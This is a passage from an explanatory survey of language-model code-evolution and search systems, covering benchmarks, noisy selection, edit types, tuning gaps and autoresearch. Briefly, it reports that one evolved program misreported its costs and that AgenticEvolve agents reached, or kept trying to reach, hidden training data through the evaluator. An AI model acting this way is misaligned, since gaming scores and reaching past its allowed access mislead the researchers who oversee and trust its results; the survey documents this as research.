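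The same advice lowered the baselines' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was tailored to ShinkaEvolve's mistakes, which the baselines may make less often. In an earlier version of the study, giving independent sampling an exact function for computing the largest possible radii let it match ShinkaEvolve's packing with 1,000 samples. When two systems each run with their own prompts, a comparison between them partly measures the quality of those prompts.

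### Changing the problem instead of the search

The uncertainty inequality shows what a person can gain by changing the formulation. It involves a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. Under certain conditions, the product of A(f) and the same distance for the transform is at least some constant C. Mathematicians don't know the exact value of C, but any valid function gives an upper bound on it.

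In the AlphaEvolve version, the evaluator builds the function from four terms,

f(x) = [α₀H₀(y) + α₁H₄(y) + α₂H₈(y) + α₃H₁₂(y)] e^(−πx²), with y = √(2π)x,

where H₀, H₄ and so on are fixed polynomials. The search only chooses the coefficients α. One of them follows from the requirement that f(0) = 0, which leaves three. Every method in the table improved the earlier bound of 0.3523 to 0.3521 and got no further.

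Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four. They also rescaled the polynomials to avoid rounding errors from large coefficients. The leading coefficient of the last polynomial, H₂₈, is 2²⁸, or about 268 million. With the new formulation and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the improvement from searching within the old formulation.

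No edit to a candidate program could have made this change, because the evaluator accepted only three numbers and determined what function they described. Gideoni and colleagues argue that existing code-evolution systems are open-ended only in a confined sense, since people fix the parts of the problem that matter most. They are responding to researchers who call code evolution open-ended because code can express any computation. A system that rewrote the problem's formulation would also need to check that a good score in the new version still proves something about the original problem.

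The experiment also suggests that different search methods reach about the same best score when they share a search space. Two further tests support this. When the researchers restricted the functions in the Erdős and second autocorrelation problems to ten steps, all three methods scored nearly the same, with 0.3824 on the first problem and 0.867 or 0.868 on the second. The kissing problem is an exception at this budget. Its results ranged from 402 to 438, all below the already known 592.

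### Evolving the parts of an optimiser

In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) kept the problem the same but changed what the model had to write. One task was to fit 11 hexagons of side length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. They asked the model for three functions instead of a complete program that outputs a packing. One function creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one disturbs it by a chosen amount.

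A fixed program written by people combines the functions. It creates ten arrangements, improves each and keeps the best. It then repeatedly disturbs this arrangement, improves the result and accepts it only if it is at least as good as the current one. The disturbances start large, to escape from a poor arrangement, and shrink to make fine adjustments. This method, called basin-hopping, dates from 1997. The fixed program resembles FunSearch's skeleton, except that the model supplies three parts instead of one.

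In three matched runs, evolving functions gave an outer hexagon with an average side of 3.9261, compared with 3.9309 when the same search system evolved complete programs. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The best run reached 3.9245, beating AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. The evolved functions also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons without another search, whereas the best complete program produced overlapping hexagons when applied to other numbers of hexagons.

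Experts improved the results further by editing the evolved code. They changed the optimiser and loosened some of its limits, and obtained records for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons. When Kravatskiy and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make similar small adjustments, its version did worse than the unedited code, with a side length of 3.9270 for 11 hexagons. Both the expert edits and the choice of the three functions relied on knowledge of optimisation that the evolutionary loop had not supplied.

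### Why the best of fifty scores is too high

Rerunning the evaluator on a mathematical construction gives essentially the same score, but an AI agent's score varies between runs because the model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly another time. Gideoni and colleagues studied this with scaffolds for AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1 nano up to ten times per question. The searches scored each scaffold on three attempts at every 2024 question, and the researchers tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

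The best scaffold ShinkaEvolve found used seven model calls. Three "experts" answered separately, a reviewer checked each answer, and an editor combined them. On the 2024 questions, this scaffold beat majority voting, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. On the 2025 questions, majority voting beat the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents. Those scaffolds' scores fell by more than 10 points from 2024 to 2025, while majority voting's fell by about 5.

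Selection on noisy scores can explain most of the extra loss. According to Gideoni and colleagues, a five-vote majority scaffold needs about 60 attempts per question to bring the standard deviation of its accuracy down to 0.5 points. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so with three attempts it is

0.5 × √(60/3) ≈ 2.2 points.

Suppose a search tests 50 equally good scaffolds and picks the one with the highest score. The scores still differ by luck. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the winner's score is therefore about 2.25 × 2.2 ≈ 5 points too high.

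The last column below shows a different case, in which one scaffold really is 2 points better than the other 49.

| Attempts per question | Standard deviation | Winner's score too high by | Chance that the better scaffold wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 points | 5.0 points | 11% |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | 29% |
| 60 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 94% |

Testing more scaffolds makes the overstatement worse, because each one is another chance for a lucky score. When the researchers reran each winner ten times, the scores on the 2024 questions fell, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from independent sampling in only 49% of comparisons.

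Testing every scaffold with sixty attempts instead of three would cost 20 times as much. Gideoni and colleagues recommend staged evaluation, in which only the top fifth of scaffolds get the longer test. They estimate that this costs half as much as giving it to every scaffold. They also compared the scaffolds' whole distributions of scores instead of their averages. With these changes, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-vote majority, which someone can write in a few lines.

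### Rankings that change with the budget

When scores are exact, the best of 40 circle packings really is as good as its score, so luck in repeated runs helps the user instead of misleading them. But repetition makes search methods hard to rank, because a method with more variable results gains more from it. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and method A's runs average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, while method B's average 9 with a standard deviation of 3. A is the better choice for a single run, but the best of 40 runs averages about 12.2 for A and 15.5 for B.

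Oved and colleagues looked for such reversals in the runs that exposed the transaction exploit. Each strategy had 40 runs of 200 steps on each of five tasks. They used the records to calculate the expected best score for every combination of fewer runs and fewer steps.

One of the tasks, the Heilbronn problem, is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

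| Strategy | Heilbronn, one run | Heilbronn, best of 40 | Cloudcast, one run | Cloudcast, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 0.02955 | 0.03523 | 0.00119 | 0.00182 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.02931 | 0.03388 | 0.00133 | 0.00152 |
| AdaEvolve | 0.03039 | 0.03498 | 0.00150 | 0.00159 |

AdaEvolve leads on both Cloudcast and Heilbronn after one run, but EvoX leads on both after 40, rising from last place on Cloudcast. The Cloudcast reversal is less certain than it looks, because *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, a later audit of the same runs, found that one of EvoX's top programs for that task had misreported its costs. The Heilbronn evaluator checks its output properly, but EvoX's lead on that task is under 1% and comes from a single set of 40 runs.

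The best way to divide a budget between the number of runs and their length also varied. With about 800 candidates for PRISM, a task about serving language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. The choice mattered little here, since even using all 8,000 candidates raised EvoX's score only from 26.254 to 26.256. AdaEvolve gained much more from extra runs, and its lead on PRISM grew from about 0.03 to 0.53.

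Oved and colleagues recommend running each method several times and reporting the best score at each budget. The $20 comparison with ShinkaEvolve covers only one budget and one way of spending it. Several shorter ShinkaEvolve runs, or one much longer run, might have done better or worse against the baselines.

### Where evolution earns its cost

AlphaEvolve's 593 on the kissing problem is the strongest result in favour of evolution in the nine-problem table, since both baselines reached only 438. But AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger than theirs, and it probably had more domain knowledge. More samples alone may not bring the baselines up to 593. Kravatskiy and colleagues tried to reproduce the earlier record of 592 by giving Gemini 3 Pro the source text of the paper describing it. This took about 20 exchanges, and unfinished versions placed fewer than 100 valid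 spheres. They argue that an evolutionary search would probably discard such an idea long before the code worked. Without the details of AlphaEvolve's run, nobody outside Google can tell how much of its result came from selection.

Matching the number of tokens makes the comparison clearer, although the result depends on the task. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, so in the audit of Oved and colleagues' runs each evolved candidate used roughly six times as many tokens as an independent sample. When both methods got the same number of tokens, evolution with GPT-5 mini won by 23% to 28% on Heilbronn. On the other four tasks it won by 5% or less, and independent sampling was slightly ahead in one case. Heilbronn was also a problem on which independent sampling did worst in the $20 comparison, so building on earlier programs does seem to help there.

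Evolution's lead over independent sampling also depends on the model. On Cloudcast, it was 53% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and at most 5% with GPT-5 mini. According to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, these margins are probably too low, because independent sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end of the comparison while evolution had not.

Much of the benefit may come from selection alone, without archives or islands. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had a model write up to 512 edits of the best program so far, kept the best result and repeated. On circle packing, this scored higher than repeatedly editing the starting program and slightly higher than ShinkaEvolve. The run used a 20-billion-parameter open model and took under five hours on eight GPUs. On the sums-and-differences problem, selection made no clear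 difference. Lange and colleagues had found that always editing the best program soon stalls, but they used far fewer candidates, and hundreds of attempts per step give a search more chances to get past a stall.

Other evidence supports the fuller systems. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) built an open-source system called CodeEvolve, unrelated to Salesforce's system of the same name. They compared it with a plain evolutionary loop and with repeated prompting from the starting program, running each three times with a small open model. The full system did best on all their benchmark problems, and on the 32-circle version of the packing problem, it was the only one of the three to beat AlphaEvolve. However, they gave each method the same number of evaluations but not the same number of tokens, which favours methods with long prompts.

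In the broadest comparison, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) found no search set-up that was best in general. They tested 30 set-ups on 12 combinations of model and problem, with 3.1 million model outputs in total. Their baseline always edited the best program so far. Occasionally editing an older program instead helped in some combinations and hurt in others. Versions with OpenEvolve's full pipeline generally did worse than simpler ones.

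Gupta and colleagues also found that a run's early scores predict its final score fairly well. They therefore started several set-ups at once, stopped those with weak early scores and gave the remaining budget to the others. For the same total budget, this did better than picking one set-up at random or running them all to the end.

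## EvoTrace: what the model's edits change

A search's final score doesn't show whether its programs improved through a new algorithm or only through better numbers in an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines the edits to find out which.

The EvoTrace dataset holds the programs, prompts and scores from 121 runs of 100 iterations each. Five models made about 10,500 edits on 16 tasks, six of them mathematical problems in Python and ten of them programming-contest problems in C++ from ALE-Bench. A companion package, EvoReplay, can return to a point in a run and repeat it with one thing changed, such as a constant or the model.

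### Four search frameworks

The runs used OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX. Sharma's OpenEvolve combines a MAP-Elites grid with islands and can add error messages from earlier programs to its prompts. ShinkaEvolve filters out near-copies and learns which model to call.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed to improve prompts, and also tries it on code. A model reads the record of a run, including any error messages, explains in words what went wrong, and writes a revision. GEPA keeps the revision only if it beats its parent on a small batch of tasks. In EvoTrace, GEPA rejected 1,708 of 2,137 programs.

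GEPA samples parents from the candidates that do best on at least one task, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each does best.

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 2/3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0 |

Candidate A can become a parent despite having the lowest average, because it may know something about task 1 that B does not.

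EvoX changes its search rules during a run. As Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, describe it, an inner loop evolves programs for W steps under one strategy. If the best score has risen by less than a set threshold, a model writes a new strategy, which is code that chooses the parent, the other programs in the prompt and the kind of edit to request. The model sees how earlier strategies performed and what the archive looked like at the time. EvoX scores each strategy by

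J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W,

where s_start and s_end are the best scores before and after those W steps. The logarithm gives more credit for gains made from a high starting score. EvoX can therefore rewrite its rule for choosing parents, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not, but people still set the threshold and the formula for J.

EvoTrace's tools build on SkyDiscover (2026), a framework from EvoX's developers that lets researchers replace one part of a search, such as parent selection, without rewriting the rest.

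### Nine types of edit

Pelleriti and colleagues read samples of edits until they needed no new categories, and then had a model label the whole dataset.

| Edit type | What changes | Example from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers or settings | A slightly different cooling rate |
| Local refinement | A detail within a routine | A bonus added to a scoring formula |
| Architectural change | A core part of the algorithm | A direct formula replaces a scan of many options |
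| Composition | A new part joins the existing ones | A swap move added to a search |
| Efficiency | Speed, with the same output | A partial sort replaces a full one |
| Bug fix | A fault | A check for a failed function call |
| Pruning | A part disappears | A final optimisation phase removed |
| Refactor | Layout, with the same behaviour | A definition moved to an earlier line |
| External dependency | An outside library comes or goes | Two optimisation libraries imported |

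About two-thirds of the edits received more than one label. The final packing program in Sharma's slides, which called SciPy to do the work, would count as both an external dependency and an architectural change. To check the model, the first author labelled 200 edits without seeing its answers. Their labels matched exactly on 74.5% of those edits.

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The study measures this with odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 40 of 100 efficiency edits raise the score, compared with 300 of 1,000 other edits. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67, for efficiency edits and 300/700, or 0.43, for the others, so the odds ratio is about 1.56. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio of 1.56 doesn't mean that efficiency edits are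 56% more likely to raise the score, because their success rate is 40% compared with 30%, which is only a third higher.

In EvoTrace, the odds ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency edits and 1.55 for architectural changes. The first figure is the least reliable because it rests on 104 edits, about 1% of the total, and external dependency was the only category on which the labelling model failed its check. The study's main example of an external-dependency edit raised the score by 0.991, partly because the parent's editable block contained only a placeholder comment, so almost any working program would have been an improvement.

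Tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score for their run as among all edits. Many tuning edits achieve nothing, but a search makes so many that they still account for a good share of its progress.

Each run produced about 100 programs, but most were not ancestors of the final one. The median chain of parents from the final program back to the start had six links on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Some of the other programs may still have helped by appearing in prompts as examples.

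### Code that comes back

One OpenEvolve run searched for a good arrangement of points in a triangle. Its program used simulated annealing, a method that accepts some bad moves early on and fewer as it "cools". An edit changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Within five iterations, another edit restored the old line exactly. The search later deleted and restored that line again.

This was typical. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had appeared earlier in the same lineage and been deleted, usually about five iterations before. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, and the pattern held for every framework and model.

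The study's main text describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but under the broader definition in an appendix, the 30% also includes lines that return with different numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The share of exact repeats is therefore lower. Some of the rise over time is expected because the stock of deleted lines keeps growing. Restoring an old line can also be the right response to a failed edit. Effort is wasted when the model tries the same failed change again, and Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing it what earlier edits deleted.

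This kind of repetition also occurs without selection. Gurkan and colleagues ran chains of edits with no selection, and most produced few new programs after the first 50 to 100 steps. One chain spent most of its length alternating between two programs. With one typical prompt, 30 repeated chains averaged 52 different programs but only six structures. Models with reasoning switched on explored more than the same models without it, but that experiment had one chain per model and prompt, so it is weak evidence about any particular model.

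### Replayed prompts and private tests

Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 breakthroughs, in which a search had reached a new best program, and sent each original prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but almost none matched the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's.

The study concludes that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the code is not. The 76% figure does not show this, because it compares whole scores rather than improvements over the parent. If a parent scores 0.90 and its breakthrough child scores 1.00, a replay that scores 0.76 is worse than the parent. In one case where the replays reached 96% of the original score, the study classifies the result as a return to the parent. Some breakthroughs, including one in circle packing, recurred reliably, but others may have needed a lucky reply.

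A breakthrough can also be specific to the tests used in the search. For contest problems, public tests supplied the score during the search, while private tests decide the official ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the private tests.

| Framework | Runs | Better on private tests | Worse | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
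| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The public score had improved in the nine runs that got worse, a sign of overfitting. The losses varied widely. EvoX's three were 1, 3 and 45 rating points, while OpenEvolve lost 1,995 points on one problem. On another, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. With so few runs, the table is better evidence that public scores are misleading than that one framework overfits more than another.

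### What tuning alone can achieve

A program can be divided into its structure and the numbers in it, such as step sizes and penalty weights. Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much they could improve a program from the middle of a run by changing only its numbers.

They first asked a language model to choose up to eight adjustable numbers and a range for each. They then tuned these numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for when each test takes a lot of time or computing power. The method tried eight random settings and fitted a statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It used this statistical model to choose 16 more settings. The procedure took 24 evaluations and one call to the language model.

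Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs tested. Eight stayed the same, and for six the best new setting was worse than the original. The study also compares 15 of the tuned programs each with the final best program from the same run, and 13 matched or beat it.

The difference between the two results is the tuning gap,

Δ = f_evo − f_BO,

where f_evo is the best score of the whole evolutionary run and f_BO is the best score from tuning one intermediate program. In the most extreme case, a run on the triangle problem reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its earlier programs reached 0.886. The gap is −0.365, so the tuned program beat everything the run had found.

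These results weaken claims that late gains come from new algorithms. If the later edits had found a much better structure, tuning an older one should rarely have matched it. But the older structure also came from the search, so the results don't weaken claims about early discoveries. In the packing example, tuning the radii can't turn a program that places circles in rings into one that calls a numerical optimiser, so a person or an earlier edit has to make that change first.

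The comparison has limits. Some of the tuned numbers set how many steps or restarts a program performs, so part of the gain may come from the program doing more computation. Equal scores also don't prove that the late edits were only tuning, since a new structure might have reached the same score. The runs lasted 100 iterations on mathematical tasks, so the result may not apply to much longer searches such as AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication.

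### Which models make good optimisers

The choice of model affects more than the quality of its first answer. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same simple loop on eight tasks, including planning round trips, writing prompts, finding equations and packing bins. Each run produced ten children per generation for 30 generations and drew parents from the top fifth of the population.

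Models that gave better answers without any search usually achieved better final results, but models with similar first answers often had very different final results. When searching for a short round trip through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B started with routes of about the same quality. Gemini concentrated on routes similar to its best ones and kept improving, while Mistral kept producing routes unlike earlier ones and stopped improving.

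Zhang and colleagues measured a solution's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier solution. A model's average novelty had almost no relationship with its final score, which is surprising because designers of evolutionary searches usually value novelty as protection against getting stuck. Novelty made a new best score more likely only when the candidates in that generation were already fairly similar to one another.

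The rate at which a run set new best scores explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the quality of the model's answers without search. This is partly automatic, because a run that keeps setting records tends to finish high. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers replaced some of the children of a model that was good at small improvements with children from a model that was bad at them but gave similar first answers. Results fell steadily on the 60-city trip and on bin packing, and less consistently on prompts. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

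Small improvements matter a lot in this study, while new libraries and new algorithms had the best odds in EvoTrace. The findings are compatible because EvoTrace's odds ratios describe single edits and this study compares whole runs. One large change can raise the score sharply, and the run then needs many small ones to make the most of it. The tasks also differ, since most of the eight in this study involved evolving routes, prompts or formulas instead of full programs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study's account of how good optimisers behave is more useful than its ranking.

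### An agent that runs its own experiments

In all four EvoTrace frameworks, tuning a number typically involves asking a model for an edit and then scoring the result. A coding agent can do this itself before it submits a program, as the agent in Nvidia's AVO does. According to *AVO* (2026), that agent often compares several earlier versions of a program within one step, and the system keeps a new version only if it is correct and scores at least as well as the best so far.

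In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such experiments contribute. Their system has three islands, each run by one agent whose conversation continues throughout the search. The agent edits a program and can write and run up to ten test scripts before submitting the program for an official score. It can also read programs from the other islands. In a control version called No-analysis, the agent can't run test scripts but otherwise works the same way. The baseline, OpenEvolve, makes one model call per candidate.

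One task was FunSearch's online bin packing problem, with the same item and bin sizes as the OR sets. The agents knew how the test items were generated but could not see the items themselves. The table shows how far the number of bins exceeded a theoretical minimum, averaged over five runs, and the cost of model calls per run.

| Model | AgenticEvolve | No-analysis | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
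| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% ($1.08) | 5.54% ($0.42) | 5.74% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% ($4.48) | 6.30% ($0.56) | 5.54% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% ($3.69) | 5.98% ($0.34) | 6.13% ($1.10) |

AgenticEvolve had the best average with every model, both here and on a factory-scheduling task, but three of the twelve comparisons were not statistically significant. It also kept its advantage on new test items. On the OR1 benchmark, its rules exceeded the minimum by 2.9% to 4.1%, compared with 5.3% for FunSearch's rule.

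No-analysis did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve with any model on either task. A long-running agent that remembered its earlier attempts therefore showed no clear advantage over single model calls unless it could run experiments.

One agent's first submission shows how the experiments helped. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and measured where the best-fit rule wasted space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free would still have empty at the end. Below 20, U(L) is simply L. Above 20, it soon falls to between 7 and 11. The new rule puts an item of size s in the bin with the highest value of

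U(L) − U(L − s).

In the earlier example, an item of size 40 could go into a bin with 58 units free or one with 90. If U is 9 for any bin with well over 20 units free, the first bin would have 18 units left and scores 9 − 18 = −9. The second would have 50 left and scores 9 − 9 = 0, so the item goes there. The agent tuned the values of U on its own sequences before submitting. That one submission reduced the excess on the official test from 6.55% to 5.39%.

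In the second set of tests, the methods had to find the equations behind 12 sets of scientific data. AgenticEvolve recovered 11, exactly or with negligible extra terms, and No-analysis recovered six. AgenticEvolve also cost less, $6.54 in total compared with $12.12, because it made 316 submissions instead of 3,988. In one problem, the evaluator's fitting method repeatedly chose the wrong frequency for a periodic term. The agents scanned possible frequencies in their own scripts and submitted the equation with the right one already set. Each method ran only once per problem, so some of the difference may be luck.

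AgenticEvolve used fewer official evaluations, but that count leaves out the agents' own experiments, so it did not necessarily do less testing. On the bin packing and scheduling tasks, those experiments made it several times as expensive as No-analysis. Peng and colleagues did not test whether No-analysis would catch up if it spent the same amount on more submissions. All three models were small, cheap versions, and stronger models might gain more or less from experiments.

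An agent that can run code has more ways to reach the evaluator. In an early No-analysis run, a candidate program found the training data through a file path in an error message. The researchers then restricted the error messages. Agents in the final runs still tried to reach hidden data, but an audit found no successful attempt. The system relied on rules and audits because it did not isolate the agents' code from the rest of the machine.

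Peng and colleagues don't establish how much of the evolutionary system such an agent needs. On bin packing and scheduling, agents made 215 submissions after reading a program from another island, and 169 of these improved their own island's best score. But the researchers never ran the system without sharing programs between islands, so the agents might have done as well alone.

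## Autoresearch and ThetaEvolve: search that changes training code or weights

Some searches change how a language model is trained, not just how fast its code runs. In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a coding agent edits the script that trains a separate, much smaller model. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores of candidate programs to train the model that writes those programs.

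### One script, five minutes, one score

Autoresearch has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluator, and the agent can't change it. The second contains the neural network, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third holds the agent's instructions, which a person writes.

Every experiment trains a model for five minutes on one GPU, then measures how well it predicts text it has not trained on. The measure is bits per byte:

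bpb = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token),

where B is the length of the text in bytes, p is the probability the model gave to each token, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Lower is better. The number of bytes doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so models with different vocabularies remain comparable. A fall from 0.991 to 0.976 means that the model could in principle compress a million bytes of text to about 122,000 bytes instead of 123,900.

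If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. In Karpathy's first published chart, the agent had kept 15 changes from 83 experiments, according to Garry's List.

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer run of 700 experiments over two days, which produced about 20 improvements. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments on one of his company's models. That gain is hard to interpret without knowing how well people had tuned the starting model.

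### One lineage instead of an archive

Each new experiment in Autoresearch starts from the latest version that the agent kept, so the search is a single lineage, with no archive of parents.

Suppose the current script scores 0.985, where lower is better. A deeper network scores 0.987 and a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, scores 0.986, but together they would score 0.980. Autoresearch rejects each change when the agent tries it alone. An archive could keep the deeper network despite its worse score, and a later edit could then lower its learning rate. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents.

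The agent can partly make up for this by making both changes in one edit and by learning from failed experiments. A single lineage also spends the whole budget on the best script, which helps when a night allows only 100 experiments.

Luck is another problem, because if the same script scores slightly differently each time, a lucky run can set a score that later, genuine improvements may not beat. Kahn reports that Karpathy told followers the next step was for many agents to explore different changes in parallel.

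### Older tuning methods on the same task

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated choice of a model's design and settings. He replied that older methods of searching for network designs were far weaker than his agent, which could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared nine methods on Karpathy's task. Each had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute runs, and the researchers repeated each search three times. All methods started from a script that scored about 0.991.

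Most methods could change only 14 settings, such as the network's depth and its learning rates. A program extracted these settings from the script, and the researchers chose a range for each. Three established tuning methods, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES, used earlier results to decide which values to try next. In other searches, a language model chose the values or rewrote the whole script. Centaur, the researchers' own method, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

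| Method | What it could change | Average best score (lower is better) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
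| Qwen3.5-27B | Whole script | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random values | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that letting a model edit code narrows the gap to the best classical method but does not close it. For Opus, the evidence is too weak to show that a gap remains. It trails TPE by 0.0002, while the standard deviations across the three searches are 0.0027 for Opus and 0.0019 for TPE, so the two are effectively tied. The result for Qwen is clearer because the classical methods reached similar scores about four times as fast, not counting the time the model took to write its edits.

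The code-editing models were also more limited than Karpathy's agent. They had no tools or internet access, and they had to return each new script in a single reply. The classical methods benefited from a ready-made list of settings with sensible ranges. The study is therefore good evidence that inexpensive classical methods can tune known settings well, as Bayesian optimisation did for the evolved programs in EvoTrace. It does not test how well an agent with tools can find changes outside that list.

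A later round of autoresearch gives some evidence on that. Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project where people had worked on speeding up training. The agent added new parts to the network's architecture, and some of them helped. People had supplied the source of the ideas, but the agent had to turn them into working code. Tests of whether agents can invent a training method are harder.

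In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes values for every run. In 30% of runs, a language model receives the proposal and the optimiser's internal state, and may replace the proposal. In one case it changed a batch size from 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. In one search, the language model handled 88 of the 275 runs but produced only 6 of the 24 improvements, so its proposals succeeded slightly less often than the optimiser's own. They may still have helped indirectly, because CMA-ES uses every result to update its search. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the runs, the average score worsened to 0.9902, barely better than the starting script.

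### From a small model to a larger one

Karpathy also tested whether the agent's improvements to a 12-layer version of his nanochat model carried over to a 24-layer version. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the roughly 20 changes cut the larger model's "time to GPT-2" from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. The later round that drew on modded-nanogpt reduced it to 1.65 hours.

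This measure is the training time a model needs to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a score that combines 22 tests. In January 2026, nanochat took 3.04 hours on eight GPUs, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. Other work had therefore saved more than an hour before the agent's changes.

The result is encouraging because both the model and the measure differ from those used in the search. However, Karpathy reported it himself, it is only one case, and the 11% measures all the changes together. Some of them may have done nothing for the larger model, or even slowed it down. The larger model is also still tiny compared with those of leading AI companies, whose training code is far longer than autoresearch's 630 lines.

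A change that helps a short training run can hurt a long one. For example, one change in Garry's List's account halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights. The model can then make more updates in five minutes, but each is noisier because it is based on less text. The extra updates may matter more than the noise early in training, but later the noise may stop the model from settling on the best weights.

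Suppose two scripts have these scores after t minutes of training:

script A: 0.70 + 0.65/√t

script B: 0.75 + 0.50/√t

| Training time | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.991 | 0.974 |
| 9 minutes | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| 120 minutes | 0.759 | 0.796 |

B improves faster at first but levels off at a worse score. Autoresearch would choose B, although A is better in any run longer than nine minutes. A small network can behave like B, because it completes more updates in five minutes but can learn less from a long run. Karpathy therefore says only that autoresearch finds the best model for a given machine "in that time budget".

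The usual safeguard is staged evaluation, which retests the best changes in longer runs and on larger models. Improvements submitted to the nanochat leaderboard must work at different model depths. Karpathy expects the leading AI companies to have groups of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Each increase in scale takes more compute, so the search can test only a few candidates at full size.

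### How ThetaEvolve trains the model that writes the edits

The agent in autoresearch can read about earlier results, but its weights stay the same however many experiments it runs. ThetaEvolve, in contrast, updates the weights of the model that proposes programs.

Each step draws 32 parent programs from an archive of up to 10,000. The model writes 16 edits for each parent, which gives 512 children. The evaluator runs them and turns the results into rewards. On circle packing, a valid program's reward is the sum of the radii. The reward is −0.1 for a program that produces an invalid packing, −0.2 for one that produces no solution, −0.3 for a reply that changes nothing, and −0.4 for a reply without a properly formatted edit.

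The system then compares the 16 children of each parent. With a standard method called GRPO, the training signal for child i is

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

The system adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to repeat replies that received a positive signal and less likely to repeat those that received a negative one. It also adds the new programs to the archive and uses the updated model for the next 512 edits.

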